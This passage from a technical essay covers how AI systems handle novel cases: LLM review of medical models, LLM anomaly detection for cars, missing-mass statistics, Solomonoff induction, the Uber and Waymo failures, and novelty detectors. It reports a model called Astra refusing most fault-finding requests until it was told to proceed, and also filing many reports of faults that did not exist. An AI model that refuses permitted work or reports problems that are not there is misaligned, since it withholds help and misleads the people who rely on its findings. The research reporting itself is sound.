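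A conventional script found all 24 faults, but Liu and Yang wrote it knowing which faults they had planted, and gave it a list of ten factors that make a stroke more dangerous. Astra had to supply that knowledge itself, much as the doctors had. The result also weakens the 1990s team's reason for rejecting its neural network, that it might have faults nobody could find by inspecting its weights. However, the study doesn't show whether Astra would find a kind of fault that the prompt hadn't described.

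Finding a pattern takes less background knowledge than judging it. In a companion study of simulated patients, *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted relationships among invented laboratory values, so that medical knowledge could not help. Astra recovered the relationship in all 39 runs with a calculation tool. They also trained a network on records that understated deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families took dying patients home. Astra identified the group in all six runs with the tool.

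Astra declined 17 of 21 requests to find or repair such distortions when it had only a one-sentence general instruction and no access to the tool. It argued, among other things, that nobody could identify a distortion without knowing what the risk ought to be. Liu and Yang concede that its arguments were mathematically correct. The doctors had faced the same gap in the data and filled it with what they knew about asthma. Astra stopped declining once Liu and Yang added a paragraph telling it to make the most defensible choice and carry on.

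In the stroke study, Astra also reported far too many problems. Of its 1,132 reports, a program could check 1,089 against the model, and 60% of those failed. Most of the failures described something real but small, but about 15% of the checkable reports described something the program could not find in the model at all. Claims that a factor worked in the wrong direction, the kind most like the doctors' objection, failed more often. Of the 113 checkable claims, 22 passed, nearly all of them about planted reversals, and 62 described effects the program could not find.

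Astra also listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 reviews of models with no planted fault. The problem at the top of the list passed the check in six of these reviews, and in 11 the program could not find it. A user who trusted the top item because it was often right for the altered models would often be misled when the model was sound. Liu and Yang suggest having a program check each report before a person reads it. They did not compare Astra with human reviewers. Nobody tested the doctors of the 1990s with planted faults either, so their rate of false alarms is unknown, even though they are known for a correct objection.

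### Traffic lights on a truck

A hospital can take weeks to review a model, but a car's decisions may need checking while it is moving. Tesla's driver assistance has disengaged because of switched-off traffic lights on the back of a truck, and its cars have braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards. The cars had recognised the objects correctly. A rule such as "stop at a stop sign" works almost everywhere, but fails when familiar objects appear in a misleading combination.

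Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, recreated both situations in a driving simulator and added scenes with objects that don't belong on a road, such as an elephant. Twice a second, an object detector turned the camera picture into a list of phrases such as "a car on the road". For each item, they prompted text-davinci-003, an OpenAI language model of the time, to answer whether the object was common, whether it could influence the car, whether the car could drive safely near it, and whether it might cause a dangerous manoeuvre.

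Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, tried other methods on the same scenes. Their results are not exactly comparable with the original ones, because their figures for the 2023 system are slightly worse than those first reported.

| Method | Study | Misleading or strange scenes caught | False alarms in ordinary scenes |
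|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, with the detector's descriptions | Elhafsi and colleagues | 92% | 22% |
| text-davinci-003, with correct descriptions | Elhafsi and colleagues | 100% | 8% |
| Statistical measure of how unusual the picture looks | Elhafsi and colleagues | 48% | 21% |
| GPT-4, with the detector's descriptions, answering at once | Sinha and colleagues | 74% | 19% |
| GPT-4V, looking at the picture and reasoning first | Sinha and colleagues | 89% | 10% |
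| Comparison with descriptions of ordinary scenes, using the language model Mistral | Sinha and colleagues | 95% | 5% |

The 92% is generous because Elhafsi and colleagues counted a scene as caught if the system raised an alarm at any moment while the strange object was in view, but counted false alarms observation by observation. A system that raised alarms at random in 22% of observations would catch 92% of the objects that stayed in view for ten observations, or five seconds. The comparison with the statistical measure is better evidence, because that measure had almost the same false alarm rate but caught only about half as many scenes.

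At two observations a second, a false-alarm rate of 22% means a false alarm every two or three seconds, which no driver would tolerate. The rate reached 46% on trips past ordinary traffic lights. Most of the errors came from the object detector, which sometimes described a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard. When given correct descriptions, the language model caught all 50 strange objects. The Mistral method in the last row was also given correct descriptions, so its advantage over GPT-4 is partly unfair.

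Checking can also take too long. Sinha and colleagues measured an average delay of 19 seconds when GPT-4 reasoned before answering, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 260 metres. They used the fast comparison to detect that something was unusual, and a slower language model to decide whether it was dangerous. While waiting, the machine made sure it could still take its safe options. In one test with a real drone, the fast comparison flagged a keyboard on the ground, and the slower model correctly judged that the drone could land as planned. On written scenarios about a flying taxi, GPT-4 with reasoning called for a safety manoeuvre in 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may well be faster and more accurate.

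Elhafsi and colleagues also compared a language model with human judgement, using a robot arm that had learned to put coloured blocks into bowls. They added an extra object to the table, which either looked somewhat like a block or bowl or did not. People flagged every lookalike and none of the other objects. The language model flagged 86% of the lookalikes and 16% of the others. The human score is less impressive than it sounds, because people had chosen the objects for their likeness.

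Neither people's judgement nor the language model's predicted the robot's failures well. The robot failed in 54% of the trials with lookalikes, all of which people had flagged, and in 46% of the trials with other objects. Among the trials with lookalikes, it failed in 52% of those the language model had flagged and 68% of the rest. The robot often reached for empty parts of the table for no apparent reason, and background knowledge about blocks and bowls is little help in predicting failures unrelated to them.

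### Errors that a reviewer shares

A second reviewer is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two reviewers each miss one bad rule in ten, only one in a hundred gets past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but one in ten does when they miss the same rules. The language model Astra reviewed each stroke model three times and either found the planted fault every time or missed it every time, so the repeat reviews caught no additional faults. Liu and Yang therefore treated the 72 reviews as only 24 independent results.

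The same problem arises if the reviewer learned from the records it is supposed to check, or from papers based on them. Suppose many papers report how well asthmatics with pneumonia do in hospital, but few describe the care they get. A language model trained on those papers could learn the same shortcut it is supposed to catch. Doctors read the same journals, and two doctors from one hospital may miss the same things. But the doctors in the pneumonia project also knew from their own work where hospitals sent asthmatics, so they had a source of knowledge outside the database.

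A reviewer can also inherit errors from its inputs. In the driving study, the language model caught only 9% of the object detector's mistakes because it received only the detector's list of objects, with no view of the road. A method that measured the detector's uncertainty caught 80%, with a similar rate of false alarms.

### Explaining too much and believing too little

Like people, language models can explain away a real problem. In one case, Elhafsi and colleagues' language model was given a description of a scene with a stop sign on a billboard. It called the scene normal, on the grounds that a self-driving car should be able to recognise and obey stop signs. Changing the order of the objects in the description reversed this verdict. But an explanation can also be a reason to reject a rule, as it was for the doctors who explained the asthma rule. GPT-4 suggested that aggressive care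 might explain the creatinine graph, but still advised investigating the data and consulting experts. It did not point out that sending such patients home could kill them.

The opposite mistake is to reject a true pattern because it is unfamiliar, as GPT-4 came close to doing with blood pressure. Human experts have done worse. In the 1840s Ignaz Semmelweis showed that doctors who disinfected their hands lost far fewer mothers to childbed fever, but many colleagues dismissed the finding because it did not fit their theories of disease.

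Liu and Yang tested how well Astra could distinguish discoveries from noise. They asked it to list every medically unexpected relationship in the unaltered stroke models and estimate the chance that each would hold in patients who joined the trial later. Of the 601 relationships it listed, 68 (11%) held, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs. Rejecting all 601 would usually have been right, but would have discarded any real discoveries among the 68. Astra's estimates only weakly predicted which relationships would hold, with an AUC of 0.66. Checking the relationships against the original training data helped more. A third of those that passed held in later patients, about the same share as for a simple statistical search, which also found most of the same relationships.

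A reviewer who checked the asthma rule only against later patients, or against the pneumonia project's test set, would have approved it. To reject it, a person or a machine has to consider what will happen to patients once doctors start following the model.

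## How much of an open world can a finite sample cover?

The doctors could judge the asthma rule because they had treated asthmatics. But every reviewer, human or machine, has met only some kinds of case and will meet others in an open world. The third disagreement among the four positions is over how large a share of future cases finite experience can prepare anyone for, and part of the answer is mathematical.

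### Kinds that have turned up once

Suppose a hospital has recorded ten patients. Four had pneumonia, three had a broken hip, and one each had gout, malaria and a burn. We can estimate the chance that the eleventh patient has something none of the ten had as 3 in 10, because three of the ten had a diagnosis that appears only once. This is a better estimate than zero, the share of recorded patients with any other diagnosis.

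Alan Turing developed this method during the Second World War while working on the German Enigma cipher, as Berend and Kontorovich recall in *The Missing Mass Problem* (2011). His colleague I. J. Good later published it, and statisticians call it the Good-Turing estimate:

chance that the next case is of an unseen kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of cases seen

If a million cases include 20,000 kinds that turned up once, the chance is 20,000 / 1,000,000, or 2%.

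This works because, if all the cases come independently from the same source, the next case is as likely as any of the n in the sample to be the only one of its kind among all n + 1. The next case is of an unseen kind exactly when it is the only one of its kind, so its chance of being new is the expected number of kinds seen once among n + 1 cases, divided by n + 1. The number of kinds seen once in the first n cases is a good estimate of that expected number.

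Even a large sample can miss rare kinds. A kind that makes up one case in a million has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of a million. Biologists have this problem with rare genetic variants, and *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) describes how they use the share their samples have missed to decide how many more genomes to sequence.

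The estimated chance that the next patient is of a new kind depends on what counts as a kind. If every combination of the 46 features is a kind, nearly every one of the 14,199 pneumonia patients was probably the only one of their kind, and the estimate is close to 100%. If "adult with pneumonia" is the only kind, the estimate is zero. Neither figure would help a hospital, so someone has to choose kinds that matter for its decision. The count also misses a new disease if a clerk files it under the code for an old one.

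### How slowly the unseen share shrinks

In many collections, such as the words in a library, a few kinds are very common and a great many are rare. A simple model makes the frequency of the k-th most common kind proportional to k^(−a), where a is greater than 1. The tenth kind is a hundredth as common as the first if a is 2, but about an eighteenth as common if a is 1.25, so rare kinds make up more of the total when a is smaller.

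Roughly speaking, N cases reveal the kinds with a frequency above 1/N. Leaving out constants, k^(−a) is above 1/N when k is below N^(1/a), so the sample misses the kinds after that point. Their combined frequency is

unseen share ∝ (N^(1/a))^(1 − a) = N^(−(1 − 1/a))

*Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2014) presents a theorem by the mathematician Samuel Karlin that makes this precise. The table shows how much more data it takes to reduce the unseen share.

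| a | To halve the unseen share | To cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8 times the data | 32 times |
| 2 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 1.5 | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 1.25 | 32 times | 100,000 times |
| 1.1 | about 2,000 times | 100 billion times |

We can tell which row applies from the fraction of observed kinds that have turned up only once, which under this model approaches 1/a as the sample grows. Suppose the million cases contain 25,000 kinds, of which 20,000 turned up once. Then 1/a is 0.8 and a is 1.25. A second million cases would add about 18,500 new kinds, roughly three-quarters as many as the first million did, and the unseen share would fall only from 2% to 1.7%. Reducing it to 0.2% would take 100 billion cases.

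When rare kinds are less numerous, for example when each kind is half as common as the one before, ten times the data cuts the unseen share to roughly a tenth. But the share is then harder to estimate, because only a handful of kinds will have turned up once and their number depends heavily on luck. By contrast, *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) shows that when frequencies follow a power law like the one above, the Good-Turing estimate becomes accurate almost as fast as any method could. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no method can estimate the unseen share to within a small percentage of its true value for every possible distribution. We can still tell from a count that the share is small, but we can't always tell how small it is without some assumption about the rare kinds.

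### When the world changes

All of this assumes that every case is drawn independently from the same fixed source. Ben-Hamou and colleagues concede that independence is unrealistic for words, since each word in a sentence depends on those before it. Patients are not independent either, because an epidemic brings in many similar cases at once.

Change over time is a bigger problem. The pneumonia records end in 1988, before Covid-19 existed. The Good-Turing estimate covers kinds that already exist but have not yet turned up, so no number of patients from 1988 could have shown how likely a hospital was to see Covid-19 in 2020. If one case in 200 now belongs to a kind that arose after the data were collected, at least 0.5% of cases will be of unseen kinds, however many old records a program learns from.

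Landgrebe and Smith based their case against machine intelligence on changing distributions. The power law gives their case some support even in a world that never changes, since the unseen share may shrink too slowly for anyone to collect enough data. But the share does keep shrinking as the sample grows, so the obstacle here is the amount of data required.

### Proof by driving

Developers of self-driving cars have a related problem, because they need to show that something very rare is rare enough. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, calculated how far a car would have to drive to show that it kills no more people than human drivers do. The American rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Let R be the chance of driving one mile without a death, which at the human rate is 1 − 0.0000000109. The chance of driving n miles without a death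 is Rⁿ. To reach 95% confidence, n has to be large enough that a car only as safe as human drivers would have a 5% chance of getting that far:

Rⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(R) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. A single death during the test would raise that distance to about 435 million miles by the same method. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, and a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would kill about 96 people over that distance.

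When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which grew out of that project, reported in September 2026 that its taxis had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, almost the distance in the calculation. By Waymo's own figures, its taxis had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. This comparison is possible because serious injuries are much more common than deaths. Over the 221 million miles to March 2026, Waymo's cars had about three such crashes, compared with the roughly 50 that human drivers would have had.

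Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it considers the distance too short for a statistically significant result. The figures therefore don't show whether its cars have passed Kalra and Paddock's test. The miles also come from successive versions of the software, and the comparison leaves out freeways. None of the cities gets much snow, so the record is weak evidence about how the cars would handle a blizzard.

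*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, objects that Kalra and Paddock treat a car as if nobody knew anything about it except how far it had driven. The many precautions engineers take before a car reaches the road are also evidence. Engineers who know why the brakes work don't need to test them at every speed on every street, but they have to justify that knowledge separately. The post also warns that developers still claim great safety on far too little evidence.

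### Covering new cases with old principles

General knowledge can also greatly reduce the number of cases a learner has to see. Most long sentences are new, so if each sentence counts as its own kind, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next long sentence is new is close to 100%. People still understand most new sentences because they know the words and the grammar. With 1,000 nouns and 1,000 verbs, the pattern of "The doctor helped the nurse" yields a billion sentences. Any noun can also take a clause, as in "the doctor who helped the nurse", and that clause can contain another noun with its own clause, so the number of possible sentences is unlimited. Newton's law of gravity similarly applies to any two masses at any distance, including a comet nobody has discovered yet.

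The less the parts of a case interact, the more a general principle reduces what has to be learned. Suppose a hospital sees 100 illnesses, 100 treatments and 100 kinds of home, which makes a million combinations. If each has its own separate effect on a patient's risk, the hospital has to learn only 300 effects. If any two can interact, it may have to learn 30,000 more, and if all three can interact in arbitrary ways, it may have to learn a separate effect for each of the million combinations. The readable pneumonia model of 2015 is encouraging because it had terms for only ten pairs of features and still slightly outperformed random forests, which can represent far more complicated interactions.

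A principle covers a new case only if it already deals with the kinds of things that make up the case. Newton's law of gravity applies to a new comet because a comet has a mass and a position. The law also predicts that two electrons will attract each other, and nothing in it shows that something is missing. But the electrons fly apart because they have charge, which the law leaves out, and the electric force between them is about 10⁴² times as strong as gravity.

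By the 1820s astronomers had noticed that Uranus was not quite where it should have been under Newton's law. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier calculated that the pull of an unknown planet would explain the difference, and observers found Neptune close to where he predicted. He later proposed another unknown planet to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it. Einstein explained the irregularity in 1915 with a new theory of gravity. Neptune was a new case of a known kind, which Newton's law covered, but explaining Mercury's orbit required concepts that Newton's physics did not have. Astronomers could not tell from the early observations that the two cases differed in this way.

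New kinds of things usually have something in common with old ones. Doctors who had never seen Covid-19 could still recognise a lung infection, give oxygen to patients who needed it, and isolate infected people. They could not work out from general principles which drugs would help. Good general knowledge therefore covers part of many new cases, which is more than a list of known diseases would cover.

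### No free lunch

Before a learner can use a general principle, it has to find the right one among all those that fit its data. The no-free-lunch theorems are about this choice. Suppose a program has seen whether two patients lived or died and has to predict the outcomes for two more. There are four possible combinations of outcomes for the new patients. Whatever the program predicts, both predictions are right in one combination, only one is right in two combinations, and neither is right in the fourth. If all four combinations are equally probable, every program gets half its predictions right on average, whether it learned from the first two patients or ignored them.

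The theorem in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) makes the same assumption in general form, that every possible set of answers is equally probable. It shows that data alone give no reason to prefer one prediction about unseen cases over another, and that any inductive bias that helps in some possible worlds does harm in others. The paper notes that people often use the result to argue for a further claim, that no general-purpose learning method exists.

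The no free lunch theorem treats every set of answers as equally probable, so it does not show that all learners do equally well in the actual world. Under that assumption, the answers almost certainly have no pattern. Of all sequences of 1,000 zeros and ones, fewer than one in a million can come from a computer program more than 20 binary digits shorter than the sequence. The rest can hardly be described except by writing them out. In such a world, doctors would learn nothing from experience either. According to *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), the theorem's practical importance depends on which problems the real world presents and how well they suit the learner's bias. A preference for simple answers is enough for learning when the data are simple.

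The theorem therefore doesn't settle how specific a learner's built-in structure has to be, since a general preference for simplicity is also a bias.

### A prior that includes every program

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed a bias that rules out almost nothing. He started from all the programs that a computer could run. Each program is a possible explanation of the data, and shorter programs get more weight. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the probability of a sequence x of zeros and ones as

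M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

The sum covers every program p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. To predict the next digit, the learner divides the value of M for the sequence with a candidate digit added by its value for the sequence so far.

Suppose the data are 01 repeated 50 times, and that a 20-bit program prints 01 forever while a 30-bit program prints 01 fifty times and then only zeros. Both programs fit the data, but the shorter one has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much weight. If zeros follow, they rule out the shorter program, and the learner relies on the longer one instead. A learner with a fixed list of hypotheses could not make this switch unless someone had already put a hypothesis with that change on the list.

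Solomonoff's *universal prior* has a strong guarantee. If the true probabilities are ones that a program could calculate, its predictions converge rapidly to them, as *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* reports. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, sets out a related result that uses the same penalty as the training of language models, −log₂ of the probability given to what actually happened. If some predictor μ in the mixture starts with weight w, then

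total penalty of the mixture ≤ total penalty of μ + log₂(1/w)

This holds because the mixture gives any sequence at least w times the probability that μ gives it. A predictor with a starting weight of 2^(−1,000) can therefore beat the mixture by at most 1,000 bits in total, however long the sequence. But a mixture that does almost as well as the best predictor can still often be wrong, since no predictor can do better than chance on a fair coin.

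Solomonoff's prior comes closest to a set of hypotheses that leaves nothing out. The theorem about general agents could not deal with a drone missing from its finite list of states, but Solomonoff's prior has no such list and includes any drone whose behaviour a program could generate. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) claims that the prior covers essentially any conceivable natural environment. Sterkenburg points out that this claim assumes nature itself is computable, which is hard to assess.

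Nobody can build this learner. Calculating M(x) requires identifying which programs ever produce x. Some programs run forever without finishing their output, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all of them. As a computer runs more programs for longer, its total for M(x) rises towards the true value, but there is no general way to determine how large the remaining gap is. The predictions are harder to approximate because each is a ratio of two such totals, and Sterkenburg shows that they can't be approached steadily from below.

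A faster computer or a cleverer formula would not solve this, because an argument the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave in 1963 applies to every predictor a computer can run. For any such predictor, we can construct a sequence that defeats it. At each step, we calculate the probabilities the predictor gives to 0 and 1, and write down the less likely digit, or either one if they are equal. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor and doing the opposite. But the predictor never gives the right digit a probability above one half, so it never learns the pattern. Another predictor could learn that sequence, but a different sequence would defeat it.

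The argument depends on a sequence designed to fool one particular predictor. Diseases don't arise in response to a hospital's software, so the result provides little evidence about how often a medical program will be wrong. It matters more for spam filters and fraud detection, where people study a program to defeat it.

Any program that stops calculating after a fixed time loses the guarantee that Solomonoff's learner has, because Putnam's argument defeats predictors of that sort. Sterkenburg adds that "approximating Solomonoff" is too easy a standard. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and for any working predictor one could design a language that makes it count as an approximation. Calling a language model an approximation therefore doesn't explain why it does well on real text. To explain that, researchers have to find out which patterns the model favours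 and whether the world contains them.

### Which cases are out of reach

"Finite knowledge can't cover every case" is true or false depending on what "every case" means.

| What "every case" might mean | Can a finite learner cover it? |
|---|---|
| Every kind of case, each with a stored answer | No, if there is no limit to the number of kinds |
| Every combination of kinds it already knows | Possibly, if it has the right principles and the interactions are manageable |
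| All but a tiny share of cases in a world that holds still | Yes in principle, but collecting enough data may be impractical |
| Every case of a kind that arises after it has learned | Only as far as its general knowledge happens to apply |
| Every pattern that a computer program could generate | No, if the learner is itself a program |
| Every possible set of answers, with or without a pattern | No |

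Cases that open texture leaves undecided don't belong in the table, because they have no right answer for a learner to find.

For several of these meanings, then, no finite stock of knowledge is enough. But the limits on stored answers and on patternless worlds apply to people as much as to machines. Putnam's argument would distinguish people from machines only if people can predict in ways that no program can, and it gives no reason to think they can. The limits also apply to knowledge that people write by hand, though McCarthy's rule about driving shows that one well-chosen statement can cover many cases. A hospital needs the unseen share of its own patients to be small, but it doesn't need coverage of every conceivable pattern. The size of that share depends on how many of its patients have rare conditions and how fast medicine changes, which the hospital has to measure.

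## What happens when a case fits no known category?

Some cases will always fall outside what a system knows. The system may force such a case into a category that doesn't fit, notice that none fits, or form a new category. The fourth disagreement is over whether a machine can notice the poor fit or form a new category. People who write knowledge by hand expect a person to add the missing category. People who rely on data expect a large model to have the concept already or to build it from others. People who favour experience expect an agent to learn it by trying things out. Cantwell Smith thought that noticing a bad category takes judgment, which he believed computers lack.

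A case is a *novelty* if it fits no category in the system's knowledge. A rare case of a known category is not a novelty, although the two can be hard to tell apart after an accident.

### A woman pushing a bicycle

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, at a place with no crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 miles an hour. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

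The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 110 metres away. Its software sorted every object into one of four categories (vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other") and used the category to predict where the object would go.

| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
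| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the next lane and standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted each object's movement from its past positions and a goal typical of its category. For example, it normally gave a vehicle in a lane the goal of continuing along that lane. But whenever the software changed an object's category, it stopped using the earlier positions, so it treated the woman as something that had just appeared. It gave "other" objects no goal and predicted that they would stay where they were. At an ordinary walking pace, a person crosses more than the width of a lane in four seconds, but the software kept discarding the positions that showed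 she was crossing.

The software in the Uber test car that struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 never classified her as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", and the software did not assign a goal, such as crossing the road, to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted her path from her speed and direction if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian.

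In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. That sight is familiar to any driver, but it was new to the software, even though Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. The software had a category for objects it could not identify and put her in it more than once, but it assumed that such objects would stay where they were. A driver who sees an unfamiliar shape moving towards her lane can brake before working out what it is.

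Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its category changes. This fix relies on the more general knowledge that an object stays the same object when an observer reclassifies it, so it needs no new category. It might have been enough to prevent the collision in Tempe. The car was still about 48 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact, and it needed about 42 metres to stop from that speed under the limits on automatic braking that the NTSB describes.

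When the software finally detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake or swerve violently. By the end of the delay, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, so the software only sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. Uber had also set Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements and found that, if the sensors worked perfectly, the car would have avoided her in 17 with Volvo's system on and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

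The NTSB named the human operator's distraction as the probable cause. She had been looking down towards her phone, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It also criticised Uber for poorly managing the risks of a system with known limitations. Any of several precautions could have prevented this death, and all were simpler than building a machine that could extend its own ontology.

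### Driverless taxis and school buses

Waymo's taxis have no operator to take over, and they have a far better record. Waymo calculates that up to June 2026 they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Seven of their crashes injured a pedestrian, compared with the roughly 93 that Waymo estimates for human drivers. Waymo made the comparison itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require it to file. A system can evidently have gaps in its knowledge and still have far fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers do.

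Waymo's failures around school buses show how hard it can be to identify a gap. When an American school bus stops, flashes its red lights and extends a stop arm, other drivers have to wait because children may be crossing. In September 2025 some of Waymo's cars began stopping for school buses and then driving on too early. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, explains why. The cars had features to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release that August changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a bus as being in the bus's way, and moved it.

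Waymo's software had a category for school buses and a rule to stop for them. A second rule overrode the first in a situation where a person who knew why the bus had stopped would see no conflict between them. This failure resembles that of the language model that recommended walking to the car wash even though it had the information that the car had to be there.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions, but the problem continued. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from a regulator to Waymo, mentions 19 incidents documented by the school district in Austin, Texas. The district had asked Waymo to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off times. By January the district had counted 24 incidents, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026).

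One of the January incidents had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes an empty Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The car had referred a doubtful case to a person, as people often recommend. Five human drivers also passed the bus while it was stopped.

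In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the 2025 update had worked. It covers 2,895 cars, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, and most of the incidents took place after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the inquiry will also look for the causes of the later incidents. Until the regulator publishes its findings, nobody outside the company can say whether the update failed or the cars had several faults that produced the same behaviour.

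In April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected that the water might be impassable, slowed down, and drove on. Waymo's first remedy was to keep all 3,791 of its driverless cars off fast roads where and when floods were likely. This slightly narrowed the range of cases its system had to handle, as the pneumonia researchers had done by leaving out patients with HIV.

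The other recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), was for cars that drove at speed into freeway construction zones. Waymo says the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. This is the only one of the three recalls in which Waymo mentions a failure to recognise something. Three recalls are too few to establish a pattern, but in these cases poor decisions about things the car had already detected were a more common problem than missing categories.

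### Practising on generated scenes

A developer can also try to make unusual cases familiar to a car's software before the car meets them. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) presented a program that generates driving scenes for simulation, including scenes with an elephant, a lion, a tumbleweed the size of a car, a pedestrian dressed as a *Tyrannosaurus rex*, and snow on a tropical street lined with palm trees. The program builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates worlds a user can move through. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* explains that Genie 3 learned from a huge and varied collection of video, while most companies train their simulators only on recordings from their own cars. After further training, Waymo's version can generate laser sensor data as well as camera images.

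Generating scenes this way applies the prediction argument. A model that has learned from video what elephants look like and how they move can generate a scene that no Waymo car has recorded. But this helps only if the generated elephant behaves like a real one. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Genie 3 could not yet accurately model complex interactions between several independent agents. A stopped bus with children, a waiting taxi and impatient drivers involve such interactions, though Waymo's further training may have improved on Genie 3.

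Somebody or something also has to choose which scenes to generate. Waymo's engineers could think of an elephant on the road, and an elephant is no longer new to a car that has practised with simulated ones. The method gives less protection against cases that nobody thinks to request. Thinking of a scene may not be enough either. Two months before a Waymo car drove into flood water, The Decoder listed a flooded residential area among the scenes the program could simulate. Waymo's recall report does not state whether the software had practised on such scenes.

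### How a program detects novelty

The simplest novelty detectors use the scores that a classifier already produces. Suppose a network gives an object a score z for each of three kinds. It usually converts the scores to probabilities by

pₖ = e^(zₖ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

In 2016 Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed using the highest probability as a measure of how familiar an object is. A developer picks a threshold, such as the value that 95% of known objects exceed, and the program flags any object that falls below it. If an object scores 2.0 for pedestrian, 1.5 for bicycle and 0.5 for vehicle, the probabilities are about 55%, 33% and 12%, so a program with a 70% threshold flags it.

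The network cannot give every kind a low probability at once, because the three probabilities always add up to 100%. It can indicate uncertainty only by dividing the probability among them. If an unfamiliar object scores 8 for vehicle and 1 for everything else, the network gives "vehicle" 99.8%. In 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune produced images that looked like static or abstract patterns to people, but that a network assigned to everyday categories with more than 99% confidence.

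Other detectors measure how far the model's internal representation of an object lies from its representations of known objects, or use a second model trained to estimate how probable the whole picture is. The second method can fail badly. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found in 2018 that models trained on photographs of things such as dogs, trucks and horses gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers, which were not in their training data, than to the kinds of photograph they were trained on.

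Even a good detector raises many false alarms when new objects are rare. Suppose that one object in 1,000 is new and that the detector flags 90% of new objects and 5% of known ones. Out of 100,000 objects, it flags 90 of the 100 new ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 known ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct. A developer can set the detector to raise fewer alarms, though it will then miss more new objects, or can make each alarm less disruptive by having the car slow down gently while it gathers more information. Uber instead had its car wait for a second without slowing down.

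### When detection is possible in principle

Some of these weaknesses may disappear with better methods, but others will not. Zhen Fang, Yixuan Li and colleagues set out to determine which in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). A case is "out of distribution" in their sense if it comes from a source other than the known kinds in the training data. The program trains only on labelled examples of known kinds. It then has to sort known cases correctly and give every new case a single extra label, "unknown". If a share π of cases is new, its total error is

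R = (1 − π) × error on known cases + π × error on new cases

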